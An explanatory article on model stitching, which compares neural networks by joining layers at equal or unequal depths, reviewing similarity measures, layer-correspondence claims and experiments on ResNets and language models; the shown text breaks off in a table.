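# Stitching neural networks across mismatched depths

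## How two trained networks are joined at chosen layers

Model stitching is a way to compare the internal representations of trained neural networks. A researcher connects the first layers of one network to the last layers of another with a small trainable connector, then measures how well the hybrid does the task. If it does nearly as well as the network that supplied its last layers, researchers often conclude that the layers on either side of the connector represent their inputs in similar ways. Some researchers dispute this conclusion, partly because stitching also works between some layers at very different depths.

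### Layers, activations and residual blocks

A neural network can be treated as a chain of functions called layers, each of which takes in an array of numbers and outputs another. The numbers a layer outputs for a given input are its activation, or representation. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the pixels and the last outputs a score for each class. Most stitching experiments use classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, so random guessing gets about 10% right.

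Training adjusts the parameters inside each layer until the scores agree with the correct labels. Freezing a network means keeping all its parameters at their trained values, so further training can only change parameters outside it.

In a convolutional network, an activation is a stack of two-dimensional grids, called channels or feature maps, and each position in a grid corresponds to a region of the image. In a transformer, an activation is a list of vectors, one for each token, which represents a patch of the image or a piece of text.

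Many of the networks in this literature are ResNets, the design that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, proposed. A ResNet consists of residual blocks. Each block runs its input $x$ through two or three layers, written $F$, and then adds the input back:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

The layers inside a ResNet block compute a change to the block's input $x$, and a shortcut carries $x$ itself past them. Stitching papers usually cut a ResNet only between blocks and count each block as one layer.

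### Building the stitched network

Call the network that supplies the first layers the sender, $f$, and the network that supplies the last layers the receiver, $g$. (Other papers say source and target, front and end, or bottom and top.) Write $f_{\le i}$ for the sender's layers 1 to $i$ run in order, and $g_{>j}$ for the receiver's layers from $j+1$ to the end. The stitched network then processes an input $x$ in three steps:

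1. Run the sender on $x$ up to layer $i$ and stop. The result is the activation $f_{\le i}(x)$.
2. Apply the stitch $T$, which turns that activation into an array of the shape that the receiver's layer $j$ would output.
3. Pass the array to the receiver's layer $j+1$ and run the receiver to its end.

As a single formula:

$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big)$$

The receiver's first $j$ layers never run. Both networks stay frozen, and only the parameters of $T$ change during training.

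The stitch is necessary because two networks can hold the same information in different channels. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) and measured how much this difference matters. Their receiver was AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, which alone gave a wrong first answer on 43% of test images. When they plugged in the first layers of a similar network without a stitch, the resulting hybrids, which they called "Franken-CNNs", had an error above 99%. A trained stitch reduced the error to between 43% and 50%, depending on the layer.

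Stitched networks are commonly scored in two ways. Relative accuracy is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's own, so a stitched network at 90% with a receiver at 95% scores about 0.95. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) use the stitched network's error minus the receiver's, which they call the stitching penalty. This penalty can be negative. When they stitched the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images into one trained on 10,000, the stitched network had a lower error than the receiver.

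### Two ways to fit the stitch

The first way, task-loss training, adjusts the stitch so that the final answers come out right. With $\theta$ for the stitch's parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ for a loss that grows as the answer gets worse, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g_{>j}(T_\theta(f_{\le i}(x))),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Training adjusts the stitch to minimise the stitched network's average error on labelled examples. The error signal passes back through the receiver's frozen layers to the stitch, the only part that changes. One variant replaces the true label with the receiver's own output for the same input, so the stitched network learns to imitate the receiver, including its mistakes. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, tried both targets and found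 that the results correlated closely. But Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, report cases where the results diverge.

Direct matching, the second way, ignores the final answers. It fits the stitch so that its output is as close as possible to the receiver's own activation at layer $j$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big\|T_\theta(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x)\big\|\Big]$$

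The double bars stand for the size of the difference, computed from the squared differences between corresponding numbers. The formula uses neither labels nor the receiver's later layers. For an affine stitch (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), this is ordinary least-squares regression, which has an exact solution. If the matrix $A$ contains the sender's activations for many inputs, plus a column of ones for the constant, and $B$ contains the receiver's activations, the best map is $A^{\dagger}B$, where $A^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$, a generalisation of the matrix inverse.

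Direct matching trains the stitch to reproduce, for each input, the activation that the receiver would have computed itself. Task-loss training accepts any stitch output that the receiver's remaining layers turn into the right class, even if it resembles nothing the receiver produces in normal use. Other objectives fall between these two. For instance, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, first train the stitch so that the activations at the receiver's final layer match, then train on the task.

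Researchers often set the stitch's starting values by direct matching and then train it on the task loss. The starting values matter because training can get stuck. Csiszárik and colleagues trained 50 stitches from random starting values and 50 from the least-squares solution. Most runs reached similar accuracy, and the least-squares starts did consistently well, but some random starts ended in poor solutions. A measured accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the best accuracy that type of stitch could achieve, and a low score can result from a poor training run as well as from a real mismatch between the layers.

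### Why the stitch stays weak

If the connector were itself a deep network, it could learn to classify images from almost any activation that still carried enough information, so a high score would reveal little about how the two original layers relate. Bansal and colleagues demonstrated a version of this problem without a stitch. They froze the first layers of a randomly initialized ResNet, trained all the layers above them, and found that this procedure could fail to distinguish a random network from a trained one.

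The stitch is usually an affine map. In convolutional networks, it is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map to the channel values at every grid position. It can mix, rescale and discard channels but cannot move information between positions. In a transformer, the same affine map acts on each token separately. The stitch is tiny compared with the networks it joins. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits*, a 2026 particle-physics paper, stitches two particle-jet classifiers using a 128×128 matrix and 128 constants, a total of 16,512 parameters.

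A stitch with few parameters may still be too powerful, so researchers add controls, such as stitching an untrained sender to a trained receiver. Bansal and colleagues found that these hybrids had a high penalty when cut at late layers but a low one when cut at early layers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) also ran this control in *Model Stitching*. They reason that when the join comes early in both networks, the stitch can easily undo the little that the random layers have done. A high score between two very early layers is therefore weak evidence that the sender learned anything.

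Another control is self-stitching, which joins a network to itself. When the join is at the same layer, a perfect stitch would copy its input, so any loss in performance comes from the stitching procedure. In the particle-physics study, self-stitched classifiers kept between 29% and 99% of their normal performance, depending on the depth of the join. Mai and colleagues use self-stitching to check whether the stitch itself improves accuracy. Their networks are large general-purpose vision models that never trained on the test task, so a stitch trained on that task could raise accuracy by itself. For comparison, they insert the same trainable stitch into each original model.

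A stitching score is specific to the pair of layers joined and the type of stitch, and changing the stitch can change the score a good deal. Mai and colleagues joined DINOv2 and SigLIP2 after layer 2 of 24 and tested them on satellite images. A linear stitch gave 26.1% accuracy, while a small two-layer network gave 51.7%. After layer 22, the difference was much smaller, with 69.6% for the linear stitch and 71.8% for the two-layer network. On small ResNets, by contrast, Bansal and colleagues widened the convolution in the stitch from 1×1 up to 9×9 and saw almost no change.

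### Joining layers of different shape

Layers at the same depth of two identical architectures output arrays of the same shape, but layers at different depths often do not. In a ResNet, each stage after the first halves the height and width of the activation and doubles the number of channels. In the 18-layer version that He and colleagues describe for large photographs, the first stage outputs 64 channels of 56×56 values and the fourth outputs 512 channels of 7×7, which is an eighth as many values in total.

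An affine map on channels handles the change from 512 channels to 64, or the reverse, but resizing the grid takes a separate step. To shrink a grid, Hernandez and colleagues use a strided convolution, which computes each output position from a 2×2 or larger square of input positions. To enlarge one, they copy each value into a square of identical values and then apply a 1×1 convolution. Joining the fourth stage above to the first would mean copying every value into an 8×8 square. The copying adds no information, and the receiver gets an array of uniform 8×8 tiles.

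The two operations also differ in capacity. Between those stages, the enlarging stitch has 512 × 64, or 32,768, weights, not counting its constants. A strided convolution in the other direction needs a separate set of weights for each of the 64 positions in a square, about 2.1 million in total. If spare capacity in the stitch made joins succeed, shrinking would have the advantage.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) resizes representations with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly, before applying a 1×1 convolution. Csiszárik and colleagues considered enlargement without additional information "questionable", and they stitched only from earlier layers to later ones in an appendix that tests unequal depths. Standard vision transformers avoid this issue because every layer outputs the same number of tokens of the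 same width.

### Reading a stitching grid

A stitching grid collects the scores for every pair of layers. Rows are sender layers, columns are receiver layers, and each cell holds the score of one separately trained stitch. The grid below shows invented relative accuracies for two networks of three layers each.

| | Receiver layer 1 | Receiver layer 2 | Receiver layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender layer 1** | 0.98 (diagonal) | 0.70 (shallow-to-deep) | 0.40 (shallow-to-deep) |
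| **Sender layer 2** | 0.80 (deep-to-shallow) | 0.97 (diagonal) | 0.68 (shallow-to-deep) |
| **Sender layer 3** | 0.55 (deep-to-shallow) | 0.77 (deep-to-shallow) | 0.99 (diagonal) |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the joins at equal depth. The upper-right triangle holds shallow-to-deep stitching, where an earlier sender layer feeds a later part of the receiver. The lower-left triangle holds deep-to-shallow stitching, which some papers call backward stitching. For example, the 0.55 in the bottom-left corner comes from a network that runs all three sender layers, then the stitch, then the receiver's layers 2 and 3. Cells mirrored across the diagonal come from different stitched networks, so their values can differ.

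In self-stitching, where both networks are the same, a cell in the lower-left triangle represents a network that runs some of its layers twice, and a cell in the upper-right triangle represents one that skips some.

When the networks have different numbers of layers, the grid is no longer square, and its natural diagonal pairs layers by relative depth, which is a layer's position divided by the number of layers in its network. For example, layer 4 of 8 lines up with layer 8 of 16.

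In the invented grid, each sender layer scores highest with the receiver layer at its own depth, and scores fall off on both sides. Hernandez and colleagues expected roughly this pattern, but earlier work supported only part of it. Bansal and colleagues always replaced the first $i$ layers of one network with the first $i$ layers of another, and for networks that differed only in their random starting values they found penalties of at most about 3 percentage points. Those experiments tested only the diagonal of the grid, where the two layers have the same depth. High scores there are compatible with low scores everywhere else, but also with the high scores that Hernandez and colleagues later found below the diagonal.

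## What it means to say that layers correspond by depth

When researchers say that the layers of two networks "correspond", they can mean at least four things, and evidence for one does not establish the others. Most of the evidence comes from measures that compare activations without building a stitched network.

### Four claims about correspondence

Suppose a similarity measure gives a score $s(i,j)$ to layer $i$ of network A and layer $j$ of network B. Let $m(i)$ be the layer of B that scores highest with layer $i$, and let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the numbers of layers in A and B.

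- The best-match claim says that every layer of A closely resembles some layer of B. One layer of B will always have the highest score, so the claim only has content if $s(i,m(i))$ is well above a baseline, such as the score with an untrained network.
- The uniqueness claim says that the best match wins by a clear margin: $s(i,m(i)) - s(i,j) \ge \delta$ for every other layer $j$, where $\delta$ is some margin chosen in advance.
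- The order claim says that later layers never have earlier matches: if $i < i'$, then $m(i) \le m(i')$.
- The relative-depth claim says that matches fall at the same fraction of each network's depth: $m(i)/L_B \approx i/L_A$.

Matches at equal relative depth are always in order, but the reverse isn't true. The invented scores below, for two networks of four layers each, show how matches can be in order without being at equal relative depth.

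| | B, layer 1 | B, layer 2 | B, layer 3 | B, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, layer 1** | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| **A, layer 2** | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| **A, layer 3** | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| **A, layer 4** | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

Every layer of A matches a layer of B with a score of at least 0.81. The matches, in order, are layers 1, 2, 2 and 4 of B, so order is preserved. The relative-depth claim fails, because layer 3 of A matches layer 2 of B. Uniqueness fails for layer 2 of A, whose top two scores differ by only 0.01.

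That narrow margin also makes the order fragile. If a second measurement gave 0.82 instead of 0.80, layer 2 of A would match layer 3 of B while layer 3 of A still matched layer 2 of B, so the matches would cross. They already cross when we read the table by columns, where layer 2 of B best matches layer 3 of A and layer 3 of B best matches layer 2 of A.

Successful deep-to-shallow stitching bears most directly on whether a layer has only one good match in the other network. If a receiver layer works with activations from several depths of the sender, the same-depth layer may still be the best match, but it is not the only good one.

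### The layer-identification test

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test that any similarity measure should pass. The test uses two networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting values. Each layer of one network is matched to the layer of the other that the measure rates most similar, and the match counts as correct if the two layers have the same position.

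They called this a "sanity check". They reasoned, mostly from intuition, that networks that differ only in their random starting values should learn similar representations. They also plotted an intermediate layer of two such networks and saw that the activations varied along similar main directions. This is evidence that layers at the same position are alike, but not that layers at other positions are less alike.

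Their preferred measure was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how far two layers agree about which inputs resemble each other. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's mean. The linear version of CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating the activations or rescaling them all by the same factor leaves it unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. An affine stitch can undo that kind of stretching, so two layers can have a low CKA and still stitch well.

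Kornblith and colleagues ran the test on ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They left out the last of each network's ten layers, which outputs the class scores, so random guessing among the other nine would be right about 11% of the time. They also tested ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, each with twelve sublayers. For these, they read the activations at four points within each sublayer, so the results form a range.

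| Measure | Layers identified, convolutional networks | Sublayers identified, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| CCA | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the directions in two layers along which their activations correlate most strongly. Its variants SVCCA and PWCCA give less weight to minor directions. On the convolutional networks, all three identified corresponding layers little better than chance, while CKA was almost always right. On the transformers, every measure did far better than chance, and CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four reading points, so the best measure for identifying layers depends on the architecture.

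CKA's formula doesn't include a layer's position, so CKA can recover the position only if activations differ from layer to layer in a way that both networks share. The 99.3% accuracy is therefore evidence that layers at the same position are especially similar. But the test only checks which layer gets the highest similarity score. A measure that put the correct layer just 0.001 ahead every time would pass perfectly, so a high accuracy is weak evidence of the margin that the uniqueness claim requires.

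A low score is harder to interpret because the test assumes that layers at the same position correspond. The measure may be poor, or it may be detecting a real similarity between layers at different positions. This ambiguity matters for stitching because linear regression, which identified fewer than half of the convolutional layers, is closely related to direct matching. Balogh and Jelasity reran the test in 2024 with stitching scores.

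### Blocks of layers that all look alike

When Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to compare networks of different depths, the extra layers of the deeper network seemed to fit between those of the shallower one, roughly as the relative-depth claim predicts. But they also found an early problem for uniqueness when they made a plain convolutional network two, four and eight times as deep by repeating its layers. Doubling the depth raised accuracy from 93.9% to 94.8%. At eight times the depth, accuracy fell to 91.3% and more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one.

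Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found a similar pattern in ResNets that performed well. They trained networks of many depths and widths and computed the CKA between every pair of layers within each network. In the deeper or wider networks, a long run of layers, mostly in the last two stages, were very similar to one another, which they called "block structure".

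With the same architecture but a smaller training set, block structure appeared in narrower networks too. It therefore seems to depend on a network's capacity relative to its training data, not on its size alone.

They traced the similarity to the first principal component, the single direction along which a layer's activations vary most. Inside a block, this direction accounts for a large share of the variation, and the layers pass it on nearly unchanged. When one direction dominates, CKA measures little more than whether two layers' dominant directions agree. Removing the first principal component from the activations eliminated most of the block structure.

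A high CKA inside a block could therefore hide differences in the directions where activations vary less. Two further experiments suggest that any such differences matter little for the task. Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations and found that its accuracy barely improved from one layer to the next inside a block. They also deleted residual blocks from the middle stage of these networks, which had little effect on test accuracy. Deleting residual blocks lowered accuracy more in networks without block structure.

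Within a single network, then, a layer inside such a block is not clearly distinct from the others in it. When Nguyen and colleagues compared networks trained from different starting values, the layers outside the blocks showed some similarity, but the layers inside one network's block were highly dissimilar to the other network's layers. Even the best-match claim is doubtful for these layers, at least as measured by CKA. Networks without block structure largely fit the relative-depth claim, even when their architectures differed.

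### Language models of different sizes

Language models are a harder test of the relative-depth claim because their layer counts vary so much. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models from five developers, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded every layer's activation at the last token. For each layer, they listed each text's ten nearest neighbours, meaning the ten other texts with the most similar activations. They measured the similarity of two layers as the share of neighbours their lists have in common, averaged over all texts.

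One example starts with a web page about ice climbing. Seven of the page's ten nearest neighbours are the same at layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, whereas two random lists of ten would share about 0.05 on average. At layer 30 of the Llama model, all ten neighbours differ from those at layer 10, but six of them are also neighbours at layer 40 of the Gemma model. So the neighbours change with depth, and in similar ways in both models.

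Across all pairs of models, the most similar layers were at roughly the same fraction of each model's depth. Wolfram and Schein tested whether average similarity was higher near the diagonal than elsewhere, and found that it was for every pair. The largest p-value was 0.0000008 in a simple t-test and 0.005 in a test that allowed for neighbouring layers being alike.

This is strong evidence for a diagonal trend, but the test is lenient about where the matches fall. For two models with $n$ and $m$ layers, where $n > m$, it counts layer $i$ of the deeper model and layer $j$ of the shallower one as near the diagonal if $j \le i \le j + n - m$. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and Mistral-7B has 32, so each layer of the smaller model has 49 acceptable partners.

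The layers of these two models also clearly don't match in proportion to depth. The early layers match almost one to one. If layer 15 of one matches layer 15 of the other, the match is 19% of the way through the larger model and 47% of the way through the smaller one. Many middle layers of the larger model then correspond to a few layers of the smaller one. The late layers all resemble each other, so their matches are only weakly unique. This pattern fits the order claim better than the relative-depth claim.

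The results also depend on the inputs. When Wolfram and Schein gave one model English texts and the other German translations, only a weak diagonal remained. They also compared Gemma-2-9B with a version of it trained further to follow instructions. The two models had similar activations at every depth on web text, but their late layers were much less similar on prompts that tested instruction-following.

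Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, approached the question with linear maps. They wanted to know whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation. If they do, a shallow model's activations should be a poor guide to some of the deeper model's layers. They took two models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, and fitted a separate linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one. They scored each map by its relative error,

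$$\frac{\|h^{\text{large}}_l - f_{lm}(h^{\text{small}}_m)\|}{\|h^{\text{large}}_l\|}$$

where $h^{\text{small}}_m$ is the small model's activation at layer $m$, $h^{\text{large}}_l$ is the large model's at layer $l$, and $f_{lm}$ is the map between them. This is direct matching for every cell of the grid, except that nobody then runs the large model's remaining layers on the result.

Prediction errors were lowest between layers at the same relative depth, forming a clear diagonal, although some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the large model is more like a stretched-out version of the small one than one that does entirely new computations. The experiment covers one pair of models from one developer, so it is narrower than Wolfram and Schein's survey, but its measure is much closer to stitching.

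*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports a different pattern for linear maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The maps worked only near the top of the models, and their success was "effectively a step function in depth". The two results may be compatible, because they were scored differently. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, a map succeeded if the other model's output head, the final step that turns an activation into a choice of token, gave correct answers to exam questions when fed the map's output. A map between two early layers could predict activations well and still fail this test, because the model may not have computed the answer by that depth.

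### Bands of matching layers

Work from 2026 mostly supports the order claim and weakens the uniqueness claim. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a method called MATCHA to predict all of one language model's activations from all of another's. MATCHA predicts each layer from a weighted mix of the other model's layers, and the weights show which of those layers it relies on. The training covered 42 ordered pairs drawn from seven models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

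In most pairs, later layers in one model drew on later layers in the other, and each layer drew on a band of neighbouring layers. The bands lay near the line of equal relative depth, but they curved away from it in the middle of the network when the models had different numbers of layers. The pattern was less clear in pairs that included a Gemma model. The weights also changed with the input, and versions of the method with fixed weights performed worse.

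To see how much the bands matter, Sudakov and colleagues compared MATCHA with a version that used only the layer at the same relative depth. They measured how often the prediction for a prompt was closer to the true activation for that prompt than to the activation for any other prompt. Between models of similar size, this happened 83% of the time with MATCHA and 73% with the single-layer version. From smaller to larger models, the figures were 81% and 69%.

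The same-depth layer therefore carries most of the useful information, but its neighbours add to it. This is weaker evidence against uniqueness than it may seem, because a mix of layers can beat the best single layer even if that layer clearly beats each of the others alone. The other layers may each supply something the best one lacks.

Other comparisons find that the pattern depends on the type of model. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that the layers of two vision models are most similar along the diagonal, while similarity between language models spreads widely over the grid, especially in the middle and deep layers. When a language model is compared with a vision model, nearly every layer of the language model aligns with the vision model's deep layers, so the relative-depth claim fails badly.

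Vision models have exceptions too. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) measures how well the nearest neighbours in one layer predict those in another. In general, early layers match early layers, middle layers match middle ones, and late layers match late ones. But iGPT, a transformer that generates images pixel by pixel, has nearly the same neighbour structure in all its layers, so a given layer of another model predicts them all equally well. The best predictors are mostly early layers, even for iGPT's late layers.

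Even where layers at the same relative depth match, the strength of the match can vary with depth. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) compares five language models at equal relative depths, on a scale where unrelated models would score about 0. Agreement was 0.64 to 0.65 at the final layer but only 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle. It averaged above 0.9 at the start, but only because the models received the same words as input. Wolfram and Schein, by contrast, found that similarity between the best-matching layers hardly changed with depth.

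### Depth order as an engineering rule

Engineers often have to choose which layers to connect before they have evidence about the particular networks, and many assume that layers correspond by depth. According to Sudakov and colleagues, most methods for moving tools between language models pair layers at about the same relative depth. Others count back from the output, pairing the last layers, then the second-to-last, and so on. For models with 16 and 32 layers, the relative-depth rule pairs layer 4 of the smaller model with layer 8 of the larger, while counting back from the output pairs layer 4 with layer 20.

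These rules pair layers very differently, yet they can perform about equally well. When Sudakov and colleagues mapped larger models to smaller ones, both rules picked out the right activation 76% of the time on the measure described above. On a reversed version of that measure, the relative-depth rule scored 92% and the other rule 87%. In these tests, the trained map between the layers could make up for much of the difference in depth.

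Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*, build depth into the choice of stitches. They combine medical image models that different hospitals trained on their own patients, so that the hospitals need not share the images. Their method first computes how far along its network each layer $v$ is:

$$p(v) = \frac{d(\text{in},v)}{d(\text{in},v) + d(v,\text{out})}$$

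Here $d$ is the length of the longest path between two points in the network. The score for joining layer $a$ of one network to layer $b$ of the other is then

$$S(a,b) = 1 - c\,\big(p(a) - p(b)\big)^2$$

with $c$ a constant between 0 and 1. If no suitable stitch exists for a pair, its score is −1. The penalty for unequal depth is mild. Even with $c = 1$, a layer a quarter of the way through one network and a layer three quarters of the way through the other score 0.75, against 1 for two layers at the same position.

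The stricter condition is that matched layers must appear in the same order in both networks. An algorithm adapted from one that compares strings of text selects a set of layer pairs with a high total score, but it cannot select pairs that would create a cycle. Crossing matches would create one because the stitches run in both directions. Suppose layer 2 of network A matched layer 5 of network B, and layer 5 of A matched layer 2 of B. Activations could then pass from layer 5 of A to layer 2 of B, on to layer 5 of B, back to layer 2 of A and up to layer 5 of A. None of these layers could run, because each would depend on the output of the others.

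Guijt and colleagues chose these rules for practical reasons. An earlier version of their method left long stretches of the networks without stitches, and the depth score spreads the stitches more evenly. Their networks also came from the same design template, so most layers had an obvious partner. The algorithm never tries crossing matches, so the good performance of the combined networks is not evidence that crossing matches would have failed.

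## What happens when layers of unequal depth are joined

Stitching tests whether layers correspond by depth more directly than comparing activations does, but Balogh and Jelasity point out that earlier stitching studies focused on corresponding layers of identical architectures. Researchers also have to stitch layers of unequal depth to learn how a receiving network works with activations from other depths.

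### A grid with one side missing

Csiszárik and colleagues did this for half of a grid, in an appendix titled "A sanity check for stitching". They trained two ResNet-20s on the same CIFAR-10 images in different orders. A ResNet-20 has nine blocks, three in each of three stages. The grid covers seven cut points in each network, one after the first convolution and two in each stage. For each pair of cut points, they trained a stitch from random starting values for 30 epochs (passes through the training images).

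Where the sender's feature maps were larger than the receiver's, they were shrunk by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small square. Feature maps were never enlarged, so only shallow-to-deep joins were run. With seven cut points per network, these joins cover 21 of the 42 pairs of unequal depth. Running only shallow-to-deep joins also left out some deep-to-shallow joins that would have needed no enlargement, because the blocks within a stage all output the same shape.

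The paper shows the results as a heatmap of relative accuracy, on a colour scale from 0.5 to 1.0, but does not give numbers for individual cells or discuss the pattern. For comparison, in the paper's main experiments, which joined layers at equal depth, most ResNet-20 joins came close to the receiver's own accuracy, but the join after the first convolution reached only about 80% of it. If a shallow-to-deep join that starts there scores badly, the difference in depth may be only part of the reason.

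A grid like this can show how much accuracy a stitched network loses as it skips more layers, but not what happens when it runs more layers than usual, because the deep-to-shallow cells are empty.

### Every block into every block

Hernandez and colleagues filled in both sides of the grid in work they first presented in 2022. They used 16 small ResNets, covering all $2^4$ ways to put one or two blocks in each of four stages, from ResNet-10 with four blocks to ResNet-18 with eight. They trained each one on CIFAR-10 to above 90% accuracy and then froze it.

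Next, Hernandez and colleagues stitched every ordered pair of these 16 networks, 256 pairs in all, joining every block of the sender to every block of the receiver. The networks have 96 blocks between them, so the block-to-block joins alone needed 96 × 96, or 9,216, separate stitches. The researchers also cut the networks after the first convolution, which they numbered layer 0. They trained each stitch for four epochs on the classification task and scored the stitched network by its plain accuracy. Every receiver was above 90% accurate, so dividing by the receiver's accuracy would not have changed the overall picture.

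They expected a bright diagonal for networks of the same architecture, and a shorter or differently sloped one for networks of different lengths. More exactly, if a sender layer scores $s$ with its best partner, every other receiver layer should score less than $s - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is some non-negligible margin. In addition to this uniqueness claim, they expected different sender layers to have different best partners.

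Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak had already shown that a layer stitches well into the layer at the same position in a network of the same design. Researchers also commonly assumed that each layer discards some detail about the image, so that distant layers hold different information. It was therefore reasonable to expect that a layer would stitch well into only one layer of another network, or perhaps a couple of neighbouring ones.

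The grids instead showed a filled triangle. For layer $i$ of a sender with $I$ layers and layer $j$ of a receiver with $J$ layers, accuracy was high whenever

$$\frac{j}{J} \le \frac{i}{I}$$

Each sender layer stitched well into every receiver layer at or before its own relative depth. Accuracy for these pairs, which lie on or below the diagonal of the grid, was near 90%. Accuracy was lower when a shallow sender layer was joined to a deeper receiver layer. For two networks of eight blocks, this rule gives high accuracy for 36 of the 64 pairs, including the sender's last block with all eight receiver blocks. A one-to-one correspondence would give 8.

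Along any row of the grid, accuracy stays high up to the receiver layer at the same relative depth as the sender, then drops. That layer is the deepest one the sender can supply successfully, but its accuracy doesn't stand out from that of the layers before it. The uniqueness claim requires accuracy to peak along the diagonal, whereas the accuracy scores alone show the diagonal only as the edge of a high-scoring region.

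The small networks had only four to eight blocks, so they were a poor test of whether relative depth or layer number sets this edge. Hernandez and colleagues therefore also joined ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, which has 16 blocks, in both directions. The triangle appeared again, and its edge followed relative depth. For example, block 4 of ResNet-18 is halfway through its network, so by this rule it should stitch well into ResNet-34 at any block up to the eighth, even though blocks 5 to 8 have higher numbers than its own.

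They took the repeated pattern as a sign of some general property of ResNets or of CIFAR-10. Their experiments can't show which, because all of them used both.

The high scores in these grids are more reliable than the low ones, because a stitch's measured accuracy is a lower bound on what that type of stitch could achieve, and four epochs is short training. Csiszárik and colleagues chose 30 epochs after seeing accuracy level off before that point. They also found that Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, trained stitches much better than ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Hernandez and colleagues appear to have used the latter, since they report a fixed momentum of 0.9. Longer or better training could therefore raise some shallow-to-deep scores, especially where the stitch has to shrink the feature maps and so has many more weights to fit. This could make the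 edge of the triangle less distinct, but it couldn't invalidate the high scores below the diagonal.

### What the untrained networks rule out

To check that the stitch alone wasn't producing these scores, Hernandez and colleagues repeated the stitching with an untrained network on one side of the join. The untrained networks had the same designs as the trained ones and scored about 10% on their own, no better than chance.

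Most control cells were low, as expected, but some in two corners of the grid were high. When the sender was untrained, the high cells were at the top left, where both cuts come early and the stitch has few random layers to undo. When the receiver was untrained, the high cells were at the bottom right, where both cuts come late. There, the trained sender had already done most of its computation, and the stitch only had to pass the result through a few random layers.

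These two corners therefore provide little evidence about similarity, even when both networks are trained. The surprising results are elsewhere. The most extreme deep-to-shallow joins are at the bottom left, where almost a whole sender feeds almost a whole receiver, and the controls scored low there in both arrangements. When the sender was untrained, the stitch couldn't recover enough information from its many random layers, even with a nearly complete trained receiver after them. When the receiver was untrained, the stitch couldn't get the class information through the many random layers that followed, even though the information came from a nearly complete trained sender.

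With both networks trained, stitches of the same size reached about 90% in that corner. The stitch alone can't account for this, so the result depends on the training of both halves. But this isn't enough to show that the two layers hold similar representations, because a trained network may be much better than a random one at carrying a class signal through, whatever form the signal arrives in.

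### Counting the blocks that run

Hernandez and colleagues found the proportional edge "quite perplexing". A simple count, which their paper doesn't include, produces the same edge. A stitched network runs the fraction $i/I$ of the sender and the fraction $1 - j/J$ of the receiver. Its total depth, in units of one full network, is

$$D = \frac{i}{I} + \left(1 - \frac{j}{J}\right)$$

Subtracting 1 from both sides shows that $D \ge 1$ exactly when $j/J \le i/I$. So the high-accuracy region consists of the joins in which an image passes through at least one full network's worth of trained layers.

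A ResNet-18 has eight blocks. If block 6 of one ResNet-18 (the sender) feeds into another (the receiver) after its block 2, the stitched network runs the sender's first six blocks and the receiver's last six, for a total of 12. If sender block 2 feeds the receiver after its block 6, the network runs only two blocks from each, for a total of four. The table below lists the number of blocks for nine joins and how much the stitch has to change the height and width of the feature maps.

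| | Into receiver after block 2 | Into receiver after block 4 | Into receiver after block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From sender block 2** | 8 blocks, same size | 6 blocks, shrink 2× | 4 blocks, shrink 4× |
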